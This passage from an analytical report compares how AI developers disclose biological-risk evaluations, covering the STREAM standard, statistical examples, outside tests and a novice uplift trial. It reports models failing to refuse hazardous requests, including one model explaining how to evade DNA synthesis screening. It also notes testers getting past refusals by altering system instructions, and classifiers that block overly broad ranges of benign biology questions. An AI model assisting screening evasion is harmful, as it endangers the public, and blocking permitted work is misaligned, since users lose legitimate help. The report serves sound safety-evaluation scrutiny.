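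These gaps matter because the scored tests do not measure whether a model can think of new threats. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens as two of the main obstacles to reaching Critical, but OpenAI's four tests for that level all measure design. EUREKA-Bench grades the novelty of computational methods, not of threats. The experts' verdict is therefore the most direct evidence in the quoted material on whether GPT-6.2 Astra can think of new threats, but it is also the hardest for readers to check.

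OpenAI could have published the number of sessions, the hours spent, a rating from each expert and a comparison with GPT-6 Astra without revealing any ideas. Because the exercise was a pilot, the experts may not have had a rating scale, but a later version could give them one.

### OpenAI's reasons and the holders of the missing details

OpenAI keeps biological material private partly for safety, but it also emphasizes that the answers must not appear in a model's training data. It has never published the 60 tacit knowledge questions it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and several of the tests for Critical use data that outside scientists or companies have not released. UK AISI keeps its own questions secret for a similar reason.

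Readers can learn from the notice about the expert exercise that something is missing and why. Other omissions are harder to see. For example, OpenAI cites earlier laboratory uplift studies as part of its evidence for the High rating but doesn't give their results where it states that conclusion. It adds that further studies of this kind could change the rating. Those studies would be more useful than four written tests to a reader who wants to know how much real help a novice gets in a laboratory.

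Only the testing group appears to have the full findings of the expert exercise. A rule against sharing details outside the group is a good way to keep dangerous ideas secret, but it also limits how many people at OpenAI can challenge the conclusion.

OpenAI identifies its Frontier Governance Framework as the frontier AI framework that SB 53 requires, and the document is also its public summary for the EU code. Its middle and top tiers for biological risk correspond closely to High and Critical. The middle tier measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, so a model cannot look safer just because other AI models already give the same help.

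OpenAI's framework sets no rules for redaction, whereas Anthropic's policy lists the permitted grounds. The framework also leaves some doubt about the status of the system cards. OpenAI writes that it documents its results in a "Safety and Security Model Report", which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and that it "also" publishes details in system cards or other reports. On that wording the card is an extra, so although OpenAI explained the gap in the GPT-6.2 card, it could argue that SB 53 did not require it to.

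If OpenAI uses a single text for both the EU's Model Report and SB 53's transparency report, the AI Office sees no more than the public does unless it asks for the underlying test records. If OpenAI publishes a redacted version instead, the office sees more than the public does.

OpenAI has publicly described consulting the US government, but not giving it a confidential annex. In June 2026, OpenAI previewed its plans and the GPT-5.6 models' abilities to the government before launch. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who was taking part. Officials could have learned a good deal about the models' biological abilities from the preview, but the announcement doesn't mention unpublished test results or transcripts. In OpenAI's published contents list for the GPT-6 Astra card, UK AISI appears under alignment and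 monitorability, which concern the model's own behaviour and how well people can oversee it.

### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models

Outsiders have also tested OpenAI's models for biological risk and published the results under their own names. SecureBio ran its own tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, so its conclusions do not depend on OpenAI's account of the model. It had earlier reviewed Anthropic's unpublished evidence for that company's Risk Report.

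SecureBio's work took less than three weeks. It received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It published a summary and a full technical report on 2 December. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to get the most out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model. One had the biological classifiers switched off, one was "railfree", and others had the full protections customers get. Comparing them let SecureBio assess the model's ability separately from the strength of its safeguards. The version without classifiers scored about 61 percent on the virology test, far above the expert baseline. Results on other tests were mixed, and SecureBio found no sharp increase in biological ability.

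The most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of SecureBio's requests for help evading the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, even without classifiers. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still explained how to evade screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Customers would probably not have noticed the difference, because the classifiers blocked all the requests in every version with full protections. It would have mattered for anyone who got around the classifiers and for approved users for whom OpenAI had turned them off.

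OpenAI had repaired the weakness by the time SecureBio published it, so the account was of little use to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repairing a weakness before publishing it. SecureBio also reported that the railfree model scored 69.8 percent on the evasion task, compared with 72.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but its summary left out the methods that worked. Readers can tell from the scores that the underlying ability is high and has changed little.

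SecureBio publishes unfavorable findings about OpenAI's models as well as favorable ones. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. The model answered 99 percent of the safe prompts correctly, so its weakness was failing to refuse dangerous requests.

Outside tests cannot replace the missing details of the expert exercise. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model by hand, but for their own assessment. Nothing in the published summary indicates that they read the other experts' internal report.

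OpenAI applies much the same tests to its specialist models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life sciences model, has headings for all four tests for Critical from the GPT-6 Astra card. Readers can compare one model with the next as long as OpenAI keeps the questions and scoring the same, but the company has said it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

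### Google DeepMind and the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. The company said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. It published a short card in mid-April. Critics complained that the card had little detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google published fuller accounts later that spring.

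The dispute returned in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

In those commitments, companies agreed to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where openness would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to share more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments, as appropriate. The exception could justify leaving out part of a biological assessment, but not publishing the whole model card late. The commitments set no deadline, however, which made Google's defence possible. For three weeks,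 while people were already using the model, the delay had the same effect on readers as withholding the whole card.

Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" where OpenAI uses High and Critical. It also sets an earlier alert threshold to warn the company before a model reaches one of these levels. The company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It said the model could provide detailed technical knowledge but did not consistently or completely get a user through the main bottlenecks. Like "struggles" in OpenAI's verdict, "consistently" is vague about how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts and one that succeeds six times in ten are both inconsistent, but the second is far more dangerous in the hands of someone who can keep trying.

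In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a stronger version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold in this area. It applied extra precautions while it studied the result further, much as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier. In November it issued a separate framework report with Gemini 3 Pro and judged that model to be below the critical level. Separating the safety assessment from the general model card makes the biological argument easier to find but doesn't by itself add evidence.

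All these documents predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they can't show how Google DeepMind marks redactions or which documents it files under that law. Its agreements with governments partly show who sees more than the public does. Google has signed the EU code, so the AI Office should receive its full Model Reports, and CAISI can run its own tests on Google DeepMind's models.

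## What can be checked from the public text alone

A reader with only the published report can recalculate a margin of error, compare a model's score with that of human experts, and judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence given. Each check needs one or two details that a developer can easily leave out, and STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists them. Three of its authors then found that some of the most informative model reports of that spring lacked many of these details. Readers cannot check an expert's judgement of unpublished conversations, and the safeguards on released models stop them from running many biological tests themselves.

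### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the research centre GovAI, among other places. Twenty-three experts from government, academia, civil-society groups and AI companies commented on their drafts. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability and has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should contain |
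|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and the ability that the test concerns, the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model, the safeguards running during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
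| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | The number, expertise, scores and working conditions of the people who took the test, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any disagreements |

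No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. The criteria on automatic grading don't apply if people grade the answers, and those for tests without a human baseline don't apply if there is one. That leaves at most 23.

A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. A report gets half a point for including everything in a short list of minimum details, and a full point for most or all of a longer list. For example, a confidence interval alone earns half a point, and the developer must also state the number of runs to earn a full point. The reviewer scores each test separately, except in the last category, which applies once to the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

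Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer that uses a public benchmark must repeat the experts' scores instead of leaving readers to find them in the original paper. The report's score measures only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for a worthless test by describing it completely.

The first version does not cover red-teaming and gives only preliminary advice on uplift trials. This is a bigger limitation than it was in 2025, because Anthropic's judgments about novel weapons now depend mostly on experts' sessions with the model. Even if a developer reported every benchmark perfectly, readers might still be unable to check the main evidence.

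STREAM does not require developers to publish dangerous details. A company that leaves them out does not lose marks if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party and includes that party's statement about them. Writing "withheld for safety" is not enough, so STREAM is stricter than SB 53.

In one sample passage, a fictional company relies partly on internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that it cannot describe. It tells readers that the tests exist and how much weight it gave them, and adds that a panel of six government biosecurity experts confirmed the risk rating.

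### How three reports from spring 2025 scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the STREAM standard, later applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). All three reports were published before STREAM existed, so a low score does not mean that a company ignored the standard.

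For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and all three authors then settled the differences. Only one analyst did the first scoring of the Gemini report. The authors also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

No report came close to the pass mark on any test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, and 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions. The best results for the Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19, respectively.

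Taken together, the reports did better. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met by at least one. Developers could therefore have filled many gaps in their own reports by copying each other. For example, all three companies used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two gave the baseline but no intervals.

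None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these gaps:

- No report included a sample question from any of the tests.
- None described the elicitation in full.
- None set out what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk.

Safety concerns could at least partly explain the first two gaps. They don't explain the third well, since a statement such as "we would have raised the rating if the model had beaten experts on two tests" would not help an attacker.

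One of the study's examples shows how a missing detail can mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it performed well. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

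The other example involves the same two versions of the test. OpenAI used the easier one, in which the model picks a single right answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 percent. When SecureBio tested them on its recommended version, which requires every correct statement and no wrong ones, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. A reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could hardly have warned readers, since SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out.

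The study covers only three reports, and the people who scored them had helped write the standard. Its results are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) lists "None" for chemical and biological tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

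Nobody appears to have published a STREAM score for a later report. Other projects have measured disclosure more broadly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used AI models to score the documentation of 50 models, and Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI got about 80 percent. That score covers safety and technical documentation in general, so it doesn't show whether a particular virology result came with a human baseline. In EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of benchmark results on all subjects, 78 percent of the results lack at least one detail of the test set-up.

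Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some 2026 reports, such as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, support this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the developer ran every automated biological benchmark three times with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response, and explains how it identified refusals. STREAM requires these details, but it is hard to tell how common they have become without a new round of scoring.

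### One score with its details removed

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its model answered 62 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, while experts averaged 40 percent. The model had web search and one attempt at each question, and its safeguards were off. Before the test, the developer had announced that a score of 70 percent would trigger stronger protections.

The standard error is the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 52 to 72 percent. Running the same 100 questions three times would not make the interval much narrower, because the test would still have only 100 questions. Readers need to know which kind of uncertainty an interval covers. Meta warns in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that the report's intervals combine uncertainty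 from the limited number of questions with variation between a model's responses.

The result is good evidence that the model beats the average expert on questions like these. The 22-point gap is about four and a half standard errors. The experts' average is uncertain too, but if there were 12 experts and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap would still be more than three times its own standard error.

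The evidence that the model is below the threshold is much weaker. A model that could answer 70 percent of such questions in the long run would score 62 percent or lower on about one test in twenty. The result also doesn't show that a novice could use the model's answers in a laboratory, since nobody tested that.

If the developer leaves out the sample size, readers can't calculate the margin of error. A score of 62 percent might mean 8 right answers out of 13, with an interval from about 35 to more than 80 percent, which includes both the expert average and the threshold. It might also mean 620 out of 1,000, with an interval of 59 to 65 percent, which would put the model clearly below the threshold.

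If the report instead leaves out the human baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 62 percent is good. It would be almost three times the expert average of 22.1 percent on SecureBio's virology test, but poor on a test where experts average 90 percent.

Without the elicitation details, readers can't judge whether 62 percent is near the best the model can do. In a sample table by McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical model's score rises from 47.3 to 63.7 percent with better software, more computing time and the best of five attempts. A similar gain would raise the 62 percent to about 78, well over the threshold. Refusals could matter as much. If the safeguards were on during the test and 10 of the 38 misses were refusals, counting those as successes would raise the score to 72 percent.

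If the developer redacts the threshold, readers can still see the score and the margin of error, but they can't check whether the conclusion follows from them. The developer could write that the model "remains below our level of concern" after a score of 62, 72 or 82. Even a published threshold is less useful if the developer chose it after seeing the score.

A developer could prove that it set its thresholds in advance without making them public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the public collection, lists publishing a hash of the plan before testing as one way to do this. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The developer could later show the file to an auditor, who could confirm that it matches the hash. This would reveal whether the developer had changed its thresholds, but not whether it had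 run five tests and reported only the four that went well.

### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, MCNAIR examined Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. The reviewers had only the public evidence. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but thought the evidence depended too heavily on the opinions of a few people.

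Readers of the public text could estimate how few experts took part in Anthropic's human-run tests. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on how much the model helped with chemical weapons. With so few, one expert's view can change the overall assessment, and MCNAIR advised Anthropic to recruit more.

The reviewers also compared the resources given to people and to the model in one automated test, in which each designed RNA sequences. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model got up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50 and a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. These prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers may have also counted the processor.

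A low score on a $50 token budget is weak evidence of what the model could do for a well-funded group trying to make a weapon, because the group could easily afford more. That doesn't necessarily mean tests should spend the same amount on models as on people. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to publish results at several budgets or justify the one it chose. Outsiders could make this criticism only because Anthropic's card gave the limits as well as the score.

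The reviewers could not check the experts' judgements without reading the conversations. They could only say that the conclusion followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it.

They also could not find out whether any outsider had assessed the chemical and biological evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a general passage that external evaluators test the company's models and that their input contributes to its risk decisions. The table of contents lists external testing in the chapters on autonomy and cybersecurity but not in the one on chemical and biological risk. This fits MCNAIR's complaint that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment in that area, though a missing heading does not prove that none took place.

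Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review, and the two main questions remain open. Anthropic could answer the question about the token budget by publishing a few more numbers. It could settle the question about the experts only by letting someone read the conversations, as reviewers with confidential access can.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

Anyone can pay for access to a released model and test it. A researcher could run a public set of biology questions and compare the score with the developer's, or send a list of dangerous requests and count how many the model refuses. Counting refusals works well from outside because a customer faces the same safeguards as an attacker with an ordinary account. Measuring the model's ability in biology is harder because those safeguards block some of the questions that would reveal it.

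Claude Fable 5, for example, visibly switches users to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when a biology question sets off its classifiers, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Mowshowitz complains that a sometimes comically broad range of questions triggers the switch. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

Suppose that Fable 5 could answer 60 percent of a virology test and Opus 4.8 could answer 40 percent. If the classifiers switched half the questions to Opus 4.8, an outsider would measure about 50 percent, which is not the true score of either model. The tester could leave out the switched questions, since the switch is visible. But those are likely to be the ones closest to weapons work, so the score on the rest would be a poor measure of the danger.

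Some researchers can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers vetted people and organizations Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI limits its biology model to qualified scientists, research institutions and government partners. These programmes exist to support research, and an academic virologist might well get in, but the developer decides who qualifies and could turn away a critic.

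The most informative outside tests need more help from the developer. For a week in April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. On SecureBio's fixed question sets, the model beat every human expert score. An ordinary customer could not have repeated these tests, because OpenAI had to turn off the filters.

Developers that give such access may also want to control what the testers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the written commitments of 12 developers in December 2025 and found that none promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

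Even with the safeguards off, an outsider might not be able to reproduce a company's test. The Norwegian research institute Simula noted in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some of the main results depended on internal methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use, which it said was common across the industry. The Canadian government's guidance for evaluators, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, lists replication by others as one purpose of disclosure, but only "where feasible".

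Open-weight models are much easier to test because anyone with enough computing power can download them and run them without the developer's filters. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as done without company involvement. Those tests concerned how well the models work on their own, but a biology group could use the same approach. Outsiders are therefore most free to test models from developers such as DeepSeek and least free to test the most capable closed models, whose developers publish the longest safety reports.

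### The trial with 153 novices

One large study measured biological uplift without relying on any developer's account of its tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with harmless materials and without human guidance. Of the participants, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

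The models were the leading ones of the time:

- **Anthropic:** the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, with Opus 4.1 added for the last five days
- **Google DeepMind:** the Gemini 2.5 series
- **OpenAI:** o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series, with GPT-5 added for roughly the last two weeks

These include the models in all three reports that Reed and colleagues scored, so a reader who found those reports too thin could look at what people achieved with the models.

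AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, but this fell just short of statistical significance.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further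 at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial therefore suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not make it much easier for most novices to complete this kind of laboratory work. UK AISI's finding that novices with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan does not contradict this, because a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

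The paper also shows how much researchers can safely publish about a study of this kind. Hong and colleagues give the size of each group, the exact standard for success, the training participants received and the models they used. They registered their main hypothesis before the trial began and have published their analysis code. They also disclose that, after the trial but before they knew which participants had used AI, they lowered the standard for producing a virus. An advisory board that included biosecurity experts considered the risks and approved publication. A developer that leaves such details out of a report on a similar trial would need a more specific reason than biosecurity.

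Companies were involved in the trial, although it did not depend on their disclosures. The models ran without safety classifiers, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, for helping to design and run the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, had a seat on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

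The results are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. To repeat the trial with Claude Fable 5.1, researchers would need Anthropic to relax the biological safeguards for dozens of novices. Otherwise the classifiers would send many of the novices' questions to a weaker model, and the trial would measure the safeguards as much as the model's ability.

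## Whether developers withhold the same things

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all keep their most sensitive biological questions and their models' answers private. Developers differ more in whether they publish basic facts such as the number of questions, the experts' score and the threshold, which would be of little use to an attacker. In July 2026 Meta left out sample sizes that it had promised in the same document. xAI once proposed a numerical threshold for a virology test, but its current framework has none for biology.

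### Meta's Muse Spark reports

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to publishing a "preparedness report" with each major release. Meta promises as much detail as possible in these reports, including human baselines where available and the time and resources spent on elicitation. It may redact text to protect trade secrets or "as appropriate under law", and it will explain its reasons as far as it safely can. The clause does not list public safety as a reason for redaction, though the reference to law may include the grounds that SB 53 allows.

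The first report under these rules was Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026. Meta and the firm Faculty built 44 private tasks, 16 of them biological, around the steps that usually stop an attacker. Staff ran the tasks on an isolated computer cluster open only to authorized people. Meta withheld the tasks and answers but published the scoring rule and the results by stage. It called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points on the experts' marking scheme, and "likely enabling" if it earned 70 percent.

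Meta's chart shows that Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 8 of the 16 biological tasks. The text gives the figure as 53 percent, which is impossible with 16 tasks. Readers can catch this error only because Meta published the counts.

The experts had also listed critical failures for each task. Meta left those results out, saying the experts disagreed about how to define such failures. That reason was unrelated to secrecy, but the omission matters because an answer could earn 70 percent of the points and still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt.

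Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers a stronger model that outside developers can build into their own products. Meta rates the model "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. With safeguards on, the model refused 97.7 percent of the dangerous requests in BioTIER, a set of biosecurity prompts. Meta does not describe its full set of safeguards because doing so could weaken them.

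The July report has a less visible gap. Its biology chapter gives no separate verdict on CB-3, the one of Meta's three chemical and biological outcomes that covers novel weapons. Anthropic's scheme puts novel weapons under CB-2, so readers cannot compare the two companies by label. In April Meta wrote that it would fully assess CB-3 when a future deployment called for it. In July it opened the model to outside developers and confirmed the high rating for the other two outcomes, CB-1 and CB-2.

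### xAI's framework and the Grok 4.6 card

xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). It now publishes one. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, lists seven biological and chemical tests, including two virology tests. The chapter takes up three of about 40 pages, and xAI describes the card's main purpose as showing where the model is most useful. The company released Grok 4.7 the following month, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

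Unless otherwise noted, the results in the Grok 4.6 card come from the version customers use, so refusals may lower the scores. Meta avoided most of this problem by testing a version without refusal training.

In its current framework, in force since 30 June, xAI (2026) writes that it "may utilize" public and internal benchmarks to measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The framework has no numerical threshold for biology and no rule on redaction.

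xAI has been more forthcoming about an outside test of its safeguards. *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the firm LatchBio gave xAI's Grok 4.6 a mix of routine biology work and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard. The model refused 59.2 percent of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones. xAI notes that no other model tested scored above 50 percent on both. But Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about four in ten hazardous tasks, and with only 46 tasks the margin of error is roughly 14 points either way. The result is not comparable with Meta's 97.7 percent because LatchBio disguised the danger in its tasks.

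### The five developers compared

The table covers the main documents discussed in this and earlier sections. The Google DeepMind column is based mostly on the company's 2025 reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is a poor guide to current practice. A dash means the table makes no comparison on that point.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests named | Red-teaming, uplift trials, RNA design | Four for High, four for Critical, several exploratory | Six, including virology | Eleven scores, plus 44 private tasks | Seven, including virology |
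| Scores | For automated tests; mostly words for red-teaming | For most tests; words for the search for new threats | Yes | Yes | — |
| Sample sizes | Partial for human-run tests | Yes, for the High tests | — | Some in April; promised but missing in July | — |
| Human baseline | On some tests | On the High tests | No | On some tests, usually as a line on a chart | — |
| Elicitation | Limits given for the RNA task | Detailed for some tests | Incomplete | Tools and prompting outlined | Customer version unless noted |
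| Threshold | In words | A number for most tests | In words | In words, with numbers for the private tasks | No number in the framework |
| Safeguard results | Block rates, in 2025 | Refusal rates, from SecureBio | — | Refusal rates for its own and rival models | Refusal rate, from LatchBio |
| Marked redactions | Yes, in Risk Reports | Notice about the experts' findings | — | Notice about safeguards | No rule in the framework |
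| Stated reasons | Misuse, business secrets, law, privacy | Hazard; keeping answers out of training data | — | Protecting safeguards; trade secrets; law | — |
| Who has the full text | At least 200 staff, for Risk Reports | The testing group, for the experts' findings | The EU's AI Office, under the code | Authorized staff, for the private tasks | The EU's AI Office, under the code |

The AI Office should have Anthropic's and OpenAI's full Model Reports too, but Meta has not signed the code. Meta says it will give "relevant authorities" summaries of the risk from its internal use of models "as appropriate", but those would not supply what a published biology chapter leaves out. Governments are therefore less likely to have seen Meta's private results than those of the other developers in this group.

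### One virology test in several reports

All five companies have used some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, so it is the best test for a direct comparison. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra and Meta's July report are the most useful pair to compare, because both companies used the strict scoring rule that SecureBio recommends.

| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 |
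|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.8% | 52.0% |
| Number of questions | 322 | Not given |
| Version tested | One that refused about 7% of the questions | One without refusal training |
| Treatment of refusals | Counted as failures, then as successes | Removed before scoring |
| Expert baseline | 36 virologists, averaging 22.1% | A line on a chart, without a number |
| Threshold for this test | 31% | None |

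If OpenAI had removed refusals as Meta did, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 60 percent, and the gap between the scores would be about eight points instead of four.

Meta wrote that sample sizes and confidence intervals were in an appendix, but the appendix only refers readers to the method in the April report. Readers can use OpenAI's card to estimate the missing figures. If Meta used all 322 questions, its margin of error is about 5.5 points either way.

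Meta published a comparison with rivals under the same conditions, which OpenAI's own card could not supply. Meta measured GPT-5.5 at 52.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.6 percent. It had measured the same Gemini model at 46.9 percent in April, so a two-point gap between models means little. Meta has no score for Claude because Claude refused too many questions.

xAI's history with this test is the oddest. xAI's *Risk Management Framework Draft* (2025), from February of that year, gave 15 percent as an example of a threshold, beside the experts' 22.1 percent. The company said it would choose the real figures later. Its card for Grok 4.6 still includes the test, but its framework no longer gives a figure for judging the result. By now the old figure would be of little use, since even the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6 percent in Meta's July tests.

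### Whether one company's disclosure makes another's safe

When companies use the same test, a fact about it that one has published is unlikely to be too dangerous for another to publish. Meta would have given an attacker nothing new by repeating OpenAI's figure of 322 questions. The same is true of the experts' average.

The first company to publish a detail may have wrongly judged it safe. Suppose five companies each hold the same dangerous detail, and each has a 10 percent chance of making that mistake. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 41 percent. Publication is therefore weak evidence that a detail is harmless, although once the detail is public, there is much less to gain from withholding it elsewhere.

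There are three more replies, and they apply mainly to details about a particular model.

**Models differ in ability.** Two of the three open-weight models that Meta tested on its private chemical tasks did not reach the lower mark on any of them, while Muse Spark reached it on 10 of 15. Publishing the two weak models' answers would probably do little harm, but publishing Muse Spark's could do a great deal. This justifies treating the models' transcripts differently, but not the number of tasks, which is harmless to publish for both.

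One report may show which models are most capable and another which refuse least, and an attacker could combine the two to choose a model. Meta named GPT and Gemini models when it compared refusal rates, but on the private tasks it called the open-weight models only A, B and C. Model A, which anyone can download, did slightly better than Muse Spark on the biological tasks, so its name might have been the most useful detail in the chapter to an attacker. The risk that details will be combined is a reason to withhold new information, but not information that is already public.

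**Safeguards differ.** SecureBio marked a group of virology questions as ones a model should refuse. Meta's product refused 86.7 percent of them in April, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 47.6 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 2.2 percent. A good prompt for such questions is more dangerous when the model will answer it. A company's position can also change. In April Meta outlined how its testers had got past refusals by changing the model's standing instructions. Customers could not change those instructions then, but developers using Muse Spark 1.1 can supply their own. Meta's other safeguards may well block the method, but the description is riskier now than it was in April.

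The inference therefore works for sample sizes, human baselines, scoring rules and most thresholds, but not for answers, prompts or methods of getting past safeguards. Most differences between the reports are in the first group, so hazard explains fewer of them than one might expect.

### Why the reports differ

A company may leave a detail out because it thinks the detail is dangerous or commercially valuable, because its lawyers are cautious, or because it never ran the test. The public record sometimes rules out one or more of these explanations, but it rarely leaves only one.

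An editing mistake is by far the most likely explanation for Meta's missing sample sizes, since Meta told readers that the figures were in the appendix. Meta evidently did not consider such numbers dangerous, because in April it had published the number of questions in another test, WMDP. The numbers were not Meta's trade secrets either, because outside researchers wrote the main tests.

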